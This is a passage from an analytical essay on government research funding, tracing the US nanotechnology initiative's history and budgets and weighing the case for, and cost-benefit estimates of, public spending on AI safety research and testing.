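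Their longest exchange appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003, two days before Bush signed the Act. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes need water and that water-based chemistry of this kind could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his factories would rely on mechanical positioning, without enzymes or water. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of frightening children with stories of runaway nanobots.

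Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler did not advocate. The argument about water was harder for him. The ribosome proves that molecular machines can build things, but it works in water and makes a narrow range of products. Drexler needed a dry equivalent that could handle much tougher materials, and he had calculations for one but no working example. Smalley showed that the evidence from biology did not support as broad a conclusion as Drexler wanted, but he did not show that a dry equivalent was impossible.

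### What the 2006 review recommended

The Act ordered a one-time study from the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies. According to the council's *Statement of Task*, the study was to examine whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used to manufacture materials and devices. Self-assembly usually means that molecules come together by themselves, as they do when a soap film forms. Drexler's factories would put them in place mechanically, so Congress had not quite asked about his proposal. A companion study was to consider whether the field needed safety standards. Its topics included self-replicating machines, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

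The committee did consider Drexler's proposal. Its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, found no reliable way to predict how well his machines would perform. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations, link them to the abstract models, and use them to guide the long-term vision. This advice on which grants to award fell well short of the central priority Drexler wanted, and his supporters found the condition hard to meet because they had mostly produced designs and calculations. Still, the recommendation to fund experiments suggests that the committee did not think the idea hopeless.

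Not much followed. About two years later, Hall could name two developments, which he called cracks in a glass ceiling. The Foresight Institute had drawn up a roadmap for "productive nanosystems" with the research organisation Battelle, and some grants had gone to mechanosynthesis, which uses mechanical force to put molecules in place and make them bond.

### The budget to 2026

The initiative's published totals, in millions of dollars and without adjustment for inflation, run as follows.

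| Financial year | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 464 |
| 2003 | 760 |
| 2005 | 1,200 |
| 2008 | 1,555 |
| 2010 | 1,913 |
| 2013 | 1,550 |
| 2015 (estimate) | 1,488 |
| 2024 | 2,248 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 |
| 2026 (request) | 1,449 |

The Congressional Research Service counted $20.9 billion in public funding for nanotechnology from 2001 to 2015, including $511 million in stimulus money in 2009. By the 2026 budget request, the total had reached nearly $47 billion, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

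These totals depend on what agencies decide to count. The figure for 2001 is $464 million in the later tables, $42 million more than Lane and Kalil remembered Congress providing. NASA reported $80 million in 2024, up from $19 million in 2015, but the newer figure includes science missions that NASA had not counted before. The $47 billion probably includes almost $5 billion in emergency money that a federal biomedical agency spent between 2020 and 2022, during the Covid-19 pandemic. If it didn't, the initiative's spending would have had to average about $2.5 billion a year from 2016 to 2023, but the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* described a request for $2.2 billion as a record.

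Most of the money goes to research and its applications. In 2024, agencies spent $1.06 billion on foundational research, $857 million on applications and devices, and $251 million on laboratories and instruments. Nanoscale research has produced metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can store gases or draw water from the air. They form by self-assembly, without a molecular factory. Several of the initiative's agencies supported Omar Yaghi's work on them, and he shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

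Safety has received a very small share of the money. "Responsible development", the category that includes toxicology and social questions, received $54 million in 2024, or 2.4% of the total. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed $15.5 million, about 1%, and nothing for nanotechnology work at the institute that studies hazards to workers. Some environmental groups had argued for years that the government was promoting nanomaterials faster than it was testing them, and one had called for a moratorium. Lane and Kalil, who supported the technology, also wanted more safety research in 2005, partly because an unmanaged health risk could halt the whole field.

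The 2026 request would have cut the initiative by almost a third from the 2025 estimate. The National Science Foundation's part would have fallen from $404 million to $131 million, while the military's would have risen. But Congress largely preserved core research funding when it finished the 2026 appropriations in January, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* found that all five agencies it examined received more than the president had requested. Actual nanotechnology spending in 2026 is therefore likely to be higher than $1.45 billion.

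For 2027 the administration again proposed cuts, some of them deeper. The NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI, quantum information science, biotechnology, and advanced materials and manufacturing as technology priorities. Nanotechnology is no longer on the list, though some of it will qualify under other headings. The foundation requested $655 million for AI, five times what it had sought for nanotechnology a year earlier. Vergano (2026) reported in *Science Policy Faces a Post-Election Shake-Up in Congress* that Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget after the November elections.

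The Senate Commerce Committee's *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) includes a section that would end the National Nanotechnology Program 180 days after the bill became law. The committee approved the bill unanimously in April, according to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Led by Cantwell, Bipartisan National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act Unanimously Passes Commerce* (2026). The House science committee's version has no such section, according to Quantum Computing Report's *House Committee Passes Their Version of the U.S. National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization*, and both chambers would have to agree on a single text. The National Academies' 2025 review, by contrast, recommended that Congress renew the initiative and concentrate it on shared laboratories and equipment. If the Senate's version became law, agencies could still fund nanoscale research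 from their own budgets, but nobody would be required to coordinate it or publish total spending.

### Did the money change the field's purpose?

Hall thought that large sums of money had pulled nanotechnology away from its founding aim, as they had AI earlier. In his account, AI research in the 1960s aimed at a machine that could think and converse like a person. By the 1970s its funding was large enough to attract political attention. People who were not getting the money used their political skills to have it redistributed, and it moved from the core of the field to applications. Researchers then built particular skills into machines by hand and stopped asking how a machine could learn them. He argued that nanotechnology repeated the pattern two decades later. Its original goal, atomically precise machinery that could make more machinery, lost out to promises of similar results by a shorter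 route.

Hall's history of AI has some errors. He blamed an "infamous Kefauver Amendment" for making it illegal for ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund basic research. The amendment named after Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who died in 1963, concerns the testing of medicines. Hall almost certainly meant the Mansfield Amendment, which Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana attached to a military spending law in 1969. It required all Defense Department research to have a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. The department could still fund basic research that met this test, and Congress loosened the wording a year later. But ARPA did come under pressure to show military results, and this hurt open-ended AI research.

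The bigger problem with Hall's account is that Mansfield wanted to reduce the military's influence over universities during the Vietnam War, not to capture AI's budget for a rival group. AI had also disappointed its sponsors. A 1973 report for the British government by the mathematician James Lighthill harshly criticised the field's results, and British funding shrank. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, received heavy funding for much of the 1980s, and the second slump came near the end of the decade, contrary to Hall's suggestion of one long "AI winter". Hall was right that applications displaced the original goal for a time, but rivals' greed explains at most part of that change.

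His account of nanotechnology has a different weakness, because the federal programme never had Drexler's aim. The agencies were already spending $270 million a year on nanoscale research before the initiative began, and their managers designed the initiative to expand that work. Drexler had made the word "nanotechnology" famous, and the officials gained from the excitement, so his supporters had some reason to feel used. But there was no budget for molecular manufacturing for the chemists and materials scientists to take over.

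Defenders of the initiative have a simpler explanation, that the people handing out grants thought Drexler's proposal was unpromising. Smalley's objections and the lack of working prototypes fit this. The timing makes it harder to defend, however, because agencies had spent about $4.1 billion by the end of the 2005 financial year, and the National Research Council did not publish its assessment until 2006. The council called the prospects for molecular manufacturing uncertain and recommended experiments. Scientists may well have been right to doubt the technology, but the government had chosen its priorities before anyone carried out the official study.

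Ordinary grant-making could produce the same result even if no one acted out of greed or rejected the idea after careful thought. In one competition for nanotechnology research centres, the National Science Foundation received 48 proposals and could pay for six. Reviewers who have to turn down that many proposals tend to prefer applicants with early results. Lane and Kalil repeated a joke among scientists that "you have to do the experiment before you can write the grant", and proposed special awards for riskier ideas. A researcher who wanted to build the first part of a molecular factory would have struggled to win a grant even with open-minded reviewers.

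Rejected applications would be better evidence than budget totals, which cannot show which explanation matters most. If reviewers often turned down well-designed mechanosynthesis experiments in favour of safer work, Hall's complaint would have some merit, though the reviewers might have acted more from caution than politics. If hardly anyone proposed such experiments, it is more likely that few capable chemists believed in the idea enough to try it.

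## Why should governments pay for AI when companies already do?

Like Drexler's supporters, researchers who hoped to build AGI in the 2000s had trouble winning grants for the machine they most wanted, and private investors gave them little help. They based their case for public funding on this shortage of private money, which did not last.

### Why investors stayed away

Basic research is a public good, because a company that publishes a better machine learning method collects only part of the value and may wait decades for it. AGI was an extreme case because nobody knew whether it would take ten years or a hundred.

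Investors gave much the same explanation at a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reports that a panel of them agreed that venture capitalists want their money back, with a profit, in five to ten years at most, and thought AGI was much further away. One of them, Tak Lo, said he liked the idea "as an intellectual, but as an investor not as much". The panel wanted governments to pay for the early work, after which private investors could back the most promising results. Nobody on the panel could say how governments should do this, though some members suggested giving the money to private fund managers such as themselves. Futurism advised readers to be skeptical of that suggestion.

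Some historical evidence supported the panel. Brundage and Bryson (2016) argued in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* that the AI work of large technology companies built on decades of government investment. Public money had paid for the graduate research of Google's founders and for the research behind Siri, Apple's voice assistant. A driverless-car competition sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency had helped bring companies into that field. Brundage and Bryson also cited the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, but the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, funded it. Their other examples show that public research can start an industry, but not how many similar grants failed or whether companies would have done the same work a few years later.

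### What Goertzel asked for

Ben Goertzel, who later proposed the AI Nanny, asked for funding more persistently than most. In 2007 he called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project*, a short blog post about his essay, said he thought such an effort could produce general AI in less than a decade. It added that he probably had a vested interest because he ran an AI company, Novamente. An advisory commission proposed a similar idea to Congress in 2024.

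Goertzel thought he needed a far smaller budget than the name "Manhattan Project" suggested. The original project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. In 2010 Goertzel estimated the cost of a team of 33 people: ten AI programmers, five programmers to make the software run efficiently across many computers, five people for robotics, five to build a virtual world, and eight managers, testers and support staff, including himself. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost about $4.3 million a year. Computers and an office brought that to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought the project would cost about $35 million in Silicon Valley and $10 million to $13 million outside the United States.

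For this, Goertzel expected to get an "AGI toddler", a system that would control a robot or an animated character and learn about the world somewhat as a small child does. He thought it might take three to eight years. He was appealing to rich individuals and institutions rather than to Congress in particular, and had already met several people who could afford it, but they wanted more confidence that the project would work. He concluded that he needed a demonstration as startling as Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that made the world take space flight seriously, but he could not easily build one without the money.

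His estimate was probably much too low. Companies later built general-purpose AI by training large neural networks, and the computing for a single leading model soon cost more than his whole five-year budget. An agency that had given him $25 million in 2010 would have been betting on one unproven design. That might still have been a reasonable bet, since research agencies often lose larger sums on projects with less to gain. But it would have been an ordinary research grant, and someone could have supported it without believing that governments should run a Manhattan Project.

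In *Technoprogressive Political Platform for the USA*, Goertzel (2015) proposed doubling the federal budget from about $4 trillion a year to $8 trillion. He divided the increase as follows.

| Purpose | Extra spending per year |
|---|---|
| A new National Science and Technology Administration | $2 trillion |
| A basic income of about $11,000 for every citizen | About $1 trillion |
| Foreign aid, mainly for science and technology | $500 billion |
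| Education, including free online courses at every level | $400 billion |
| New ways of exchanging value, such as cryptocurrencies | $100 billion |

The new agency would absorb NASA and the National Institutes of Health. It would spend about $250 billion a year on each of seven fields: biotechnology, nanotechnology, new kinds of computer, AI, clean energy, human well-being and space. That comes to about $1.75 trillion a year, with the rest left for other sciences. The nanotechnology money would cover Drexler's molecular assemblers as well as nanoscale research, and the AI money would also cover robotics and ways of making people more intelligent. The agency would fund government laboratories, universities and start-ups, and invest in more established companies.

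Besides pointing to the shortage of private money, Goertzel argued that government-funded research had produced most fundamental breakthroughs, while companies had turned them into products and kept the profits. He wanted to tax wealthy companies and individuals more heavily and spend the proceeds on research the public had helped choose. He had doubts about governments too, but trusted them more than large corporations to guide the arrival of the Singularity.

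He introduced the budget with the words "Hands waving wildly", and its figures hold up poorly when checked. Paying every citizen $11,000 would cost more than $3 trillion, most of which would have had to come from existing welfare programmes. He cited Sweden as proof that a country could prosper with public spending at half of national income, but that figure includes Swedish local government, while his $8 trillion left out spending by American states and cities. The nanotechnology share alone was about 170 times the federal nanotechnology programme's funding that year, and far too few people were working on molecular assemblers to use it.

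The platform also put very little emphasis on safety and was overwhelmingly a request for capability. Goertzel mentioned killer robots and "nano-goo" as things everyone would like to avoid. The project on his wish list closest to safety research was a set of virtual worlds where young AGIs would learn human knowledge and values.

### Kurzweil and the defensive technologies

In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, given to the House science committee, Kurzweil (2003) asked Congress to "greatly increase our investment explicitly in the defensive technologies" and to speed up their regulatory approval. He rejected Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research because he thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave the least responsible people with all the expertise.

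His first priority was antiviral medicine, because he considered engineered viruses a nearer danger than nanomachines. He wanted drugs that worked against many viruses, since there would be no time to develop a separate treatment for each new one. He thought it was too early to build specific defences against nanomachines, because nobody yet knew what a dangerous one would look like. Engineers, he said, could not have written antivirus software before the first computer virus. In the meantime he wanted more money for studies like the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines. He also suggested copying the Human Genome Project, which had set aside 3% to 5% of its budgets for ethical, legal and social questions. In the nanotechnology programme, the nearest equivalent, which also includes toxicology, received 2.4% of the budget in 2024.

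Kurzweil was reassured that an almost unregulated industry had kept computer viruses to a nuisance. This example fits awkwardly in a case for public funding, because antivirus companies had paying customers. Attacks were common, and each customer could protect its own machines. Hardly anyone will pay for a drug against a virus that does not exist yet. When Covid-19 appeared in late 2019, there was still no approved antiviral drug for any human coronavirus. Kurzweil's case for public money is therefore much stronger for rare disasters than for everyday ones, and a catastrophe from advanced AI would be a rare disaster.

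### What private investment changed

The investors in Prague were soon proved wrong about AGI. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a company whose stated purpose was to build it, and the other investors rushed to follow after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. One member of the panel, Marian Gazdik, had complained that investors are like sheep and always wait for somebody else to make the first big move. That complaint was a better guide to what happened than the panel's main conclusion.

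In October 2026 *Fortune* reported spending plans suggesting that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could together make capital investments of up to about $740 billion that year. That is nearly three times what Goertzel wanted a government to spend annually on AI, robotics and human intelligence combined, and his figure had looked absurd eleven years earlier.

Federal spending on AI research and development is tiny beside the four companies' planned capital spending. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the yearly report of the programme that coordinates federal computing research, put the president's request for AI research and development at $2.8 billion for the 2026 financial year. At the planned rate, the four companies would spend that much in about 33 hours. But the two figures measure different things. Capital spending pays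 for buildings, chips and power equipment, some of it unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and it leaves out most researchers' salaries. A fair comparison of research budgets would show a smaller but still very wide gap.

Governments can no longer justify funding AI on the grounds that AGI would otherwise go unbuilt. Another billion dollars of public money for general capability research would add little to what companies already do, and might only pay the same people higher salaries. The old argument now justifies only research that still looks too distant or unprofitable for companies, such as learning methods unlike the ones they use, or data that anyone may use. The government seems to accept this, as NITRD describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments".

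### Safety as a public good

Private wealth weakens the public-good argument for safety much less. Suppose a company could fund a $100 million research project that would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, 95% of which would fall on people outside the company. The company would save only $50 million, so it would lose $50 million overall, while society as a whole would come out $900 million ahead. The project would be a bad investment for the company however rich it was.

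Competition also discourages companies from paying for safety research. If one company publishes its results, rivals get the same protection for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A company that keeps its results secret makes only its own systems safer. Liability law cannot fully correct this, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

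Companies do have their own reasons to pay for safety, however. Customers will not trust important work to an AI that lies to them or deletes their files. Accidents bring lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation, and many AI researchers would rather not work for a reckless employer. If a company lost control of a superintelligence, its executives would be harmed too. Safety research can also improve the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as work on safety, and it later helped to turn erratic text generators into popular chatbots.

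This reply is convincing for faults that customers notice. It is less convincing where the harm falls on people other than the customers, where the danger will appear only in later, more powerful systems, or where an honest result would delay a profitable release. A government that funds work on faults customers notice may only be paying for what companies would have funded anyway. The public-good argument therefore supports funding only part of AI safety, and the people running the programme would have to keep checking what companies are likely to do without it.

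*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what such a programme might buy. Researchers rated 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security. They judged whether solving each area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage), and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. An area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores, each out of five.

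Research on how AI abilities emerge as models grow, which could help people forecast them, scored highest. Tests of whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second, and tests for deception and scheming ranked third. Monitoring AI agents and testing models' hacking abilities completed the top five. Eight other areas, including protecting the files that contain a trained model and working out how models reason internally, looked very important but too hard for $10 million.

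The ranking is fragile because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and the top three areas had just three or four ratings each. Most respondents were rating fields they worked in, so unsurprisingly 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and ready for funding. Respondents also judged the value of extra research regardless of who paid for it. AI companies already do some work on monitoring agents and testing for hacking, and no question covered how much of it they would do without public funding. The survey is therefore better evidence that useful projects exist than that governments need to fund them.

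### Outside testers and university computers

Testing is the easiest part of AI safety to justify as a public expense. A company that tests its own model has a financial stake in the result. Even an honest company may choose easier tests or stop looking once the results are good enough. A public body can put every company's models through the same tests. It can also use classified information about weapons, which private testers usually lack.

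In the United States this job belongs mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" for all the centre would have to do. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the proposal and conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount.

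The centre's other difficulty is getting access to companies' data, which money would not solve. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a separate bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in April, would authorise $10 million for the centre in 2027. The centre's duties would include measuring what AI systems can do over time, attacking them to find their flaws, and studying how they might threaten national security. But nothing in the bill's section on the centre would require a company to share data, and no agency could use what a company did share to regulate it. These terms may persuade companies to cooperate, but a company with something to hide could still decline, however large the centre's budget was.

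The argument for university computing is that people outside companies need to be able to study advanced AI. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computers, data and software. The House committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make it permanent. Roll Call reported that Obernolte feared the rising cost of computing would leave advanced research to large companies "behind closed doors". Speakers were already discussing unequal access to computing power at a 2019 workshop, which *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarised. One speaker, Zhao Jin, had found that the movement of AI professors from American universities to companies had grown exponentially since 2010.

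No university computing system will match the companies' data centres, but examining a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one. O'Brien and colleagues recommended subsidised access to the most advanced models as one of several ways to ease a skills shortage and coordination failures. University researchers can also publish findings that a company would prefer to keep quiet. However, they can use the same machines to make AI more powerful, so public computing is only partly a safety measure unless somebody reserves time on it for safety work.

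### What governments spend now

The table separates programmes by their main purpose. The American research total includes work on AI security and testing methods, so some of it could count as safety.

| Main purpose | Programme | Amount | Year and status | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and applications | US federal AI research and development | $2.8 billion | 2026, requested | AI research across many civilian and military agencies |
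| Infrastructure | US AI supercomputers | $1.2 billion | 2027, requested | Computers for research |
| Infrastructure | EU AI "gigafactories" | About €30 billion | Plan as of November 2026, over several years | Seven large computing centres, with private as well as public money |
| Safety | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | 2026, appropriated | The centre's testing and standards work |
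| Safety | UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025, yearly budget | Testing and research on serious AI risks |
| Safety | UK Alignment Project | £15 million | 2025, total at launch | Grants for making AI do what people intend, with some private money |
| Safety | UK Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million | From 2024, total over several years | Research on mathematical guarantees of safety |

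The supercomputer figure comes from *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented the plan for seven gigafactories in November, according to the news agency Xinhua. The Safeguarded AI programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute leads and whose other backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business, so adding up the British rows would probably count some money twice.

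Britain's institute has roughly nine times the budget of its American counterpart, though Britain's economy is about an eighth the size. The American figure also looks low by Kurzweil's standard, the 3% to 5% that the Human Genome Project set aside for social and ethical questions. The same share of the government's AI research request would be $84 million to $140 million, while CAISI's $10 million is about a third of 1%. Other agencies also fund some safety research, so the true American share is higher, but it is hard to find in the published totals.

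AI research in general is also a small part of federal science. The president requested $181.4 billion for all research and development in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the AI request is about 1.5% of that. It is still almost twice the nanotechnology request for the same year. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported a further promise in July, when overall federal research funding was due to fall. That money is for using AI in science, which could mean buying tools for biologists and physicists as much as studying AI itself.

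These research totals depend on what officials count as AI. NITRD distinguishes "core" AI research, which is mainly about AI, from "crosscut" AI research, which is mainly about something else, such as robotics or cybersecurity. For 2025, Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* found $1.954 billion for core AI and $1.361 billion for crosscut AI, or about $3.3 billion in all. The National Institutes of Health had $309 million for core AI alone and $1.12 billion when crosscut AI was included. The 2025 figures are planned amounts because NITRD based them on the president's budget request.

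The $2.8 billion request for 2026 looks like a cut of about 16% compared with the full 2025 total, but like a rise of 43% against the core figure alone. A comparison between the two years is valid only if both totals cover the same categories.

Agencies can also relabel work they were already doing. A hospital study that uses machine learning to read scans might be counted as medical research one year and AI research the next, with the same staff and budget. Mishra and colleagues warned that the lack of an agreed definition of AI affects estimates of public investment, and an agency has a strong incentive to choose a broad definition when the White House has made AI a priority. AI spending could grow on paper, as NASA's nanotechnology total did, without funding any more researchers or computers.

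## How much public spending on AI safety would be worth it?

Companies may neglect some kinds of safety research, but a government still needs a way to decide how much to spend on them. Economists usually use a cost-benefit test. Safety spending passes if the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, is greater than the cost.

### A break-even calculation

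American agencies already put a money value on saving lives when they write rules for cars, aircraft and pollution. They base it on how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

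Suppose a government counts only the roughly 330 million Americans alive today. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so a $10 billion safety programme breaks even if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by about three in a million. The threshold is proportional to the cost, so a $100 billion programme would have to cut that chance by about 30 in a million. A $10 million programme, roughly what Congress gives the federal AI testing centre in a year, would have to cut it by about three in a billion.

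These thresholds look low, but that doesn't show that any programme would meet them. The value of a life is the best understood part of the calculation, and the US Department of Transportation puts it between about $7 million and $16.5 million. Estimates of the risk from AI vary much more, but the size of that risk mostly just limits how much a programme could remove. The most important factor is how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured. There is no equivalent of a drug trial, because nobody can run the next decade twice with different safety budgets. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers whether $10 million would bring measurable progress in a field, which is much easier to judge than how much the money would change the odds of extinction.

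### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) noted that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. He thought the risk from AI was probably at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

His model has one representative person, who divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, at the end of a "time of perils" lasting ten years. If the person survives, they enjoy the rest of their life. They should keep spending on safety until the enjoyment they lose from the last dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones rearranged this condition into a short formula:

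*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, *v* is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones used figures he considered low: 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 years for *v*. Their product is 1.8%, so it could be right to spend nearly 2% of GDP on safety.

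The full model needs a curve linking spending to risk. Jones assumed that the risk is 1% with no spending, and that even unlimited spending could remove only half of it. He also assumed that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, which he described in later slides as cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He gave no weight to future generations. With these inputs, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%.

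Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
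| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation, as large as today's, also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

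These percentages do not fit the simple break-even test. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Yet the model's recommended spending over the decade is more than one and a half years' GDP. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, because the formula includes the risk reduction from all ten years of spending but only one year's lost consumption.

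If the model counts all ten years of lost consumption, optimal spending in the baseline case falls to zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are too high as well. But the corrected model still supports heavy spending if the risk is higher. Jones cited a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline inputs unchanged, optimal spending is still about 8% of GDP a year.

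Jones has been less definite about the amount than his tables suggest. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," he told Gilson (2026), though he was sure it was far more than anyone was spending. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) said that spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion, would be easy to justify. The quick calculation beside that figure multiplies the risk by the value of a life and, as he acknowledges on the slide, leaves out how well the spending works.

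### Shulman and Thornley's package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley priced a list of actual measures. They considered nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

The risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these disasters is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% over a decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

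Their package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The listed items total about $320 billion, nearly all of it for biological defences such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, about 3% of the listed total.

They assumed that the whole package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

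1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

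The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost on deliberately cautious figures. Americans alive today would get about 80% of it, or $517 billion, which is more than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley thought a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points was more likely. With that cut, valuing each life at $11.8 million and using a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

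The weak point is the estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, they asked readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and claimed that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They called this "a low bar". That may well be true, but the thought experiment only restates the estimate in a form that is easier to picture. On their cautious figures, the package would not be worth its cost if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

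Shulman and Thornley had better evidence for the pandemic measures. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost. No comparable historical record supports the AI measures. Shulman and Thornley also did not estimate the effect of the AI measures separately, so a reader could accept their overall calculation and still doubt that the $10 billion for AI would be worth spending.

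### Risk reduction per dollar

Jones starts from almost the same level of risk as Shulman and Thornley, who use Ord's estimate of 10% over a century. That is about 1% a decade, which is Jones's baseline. But the two papers assume very different effects from spending, which the table compares on a common scale.

| Source of the assumption | Fall in the chance of catastrophe for each $10 billion |
|---|---|
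| Jones, 1% risk | About 1 in a million |
| Jones, 5% risk | About 6 in a million |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious figure | 25 in a million |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred figure | 125 in a million |

The first row is below the break-even point of three in a million and the others are above it. Shulman and Thornley's cautious way of valuing lives raises the break-even point to about 15 in a million, because it counts fewer deaths, places a lower value on each and discounts the result. Their package is still above that point, but both rows for Jones would be below it.

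The comparison is rough, since Shulman and Thornley's figures are averages for a package made up mostly of biological defences. Jones's curve also probably makes small programmes look worse than they are. He set it by asking what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, and the curve is so smooth that the first $10 billion does hardly more good than the next. A sensible agency would fund the most promising projects first, so a few billion dollars could be worth spending even if hundreds of billions would not be.

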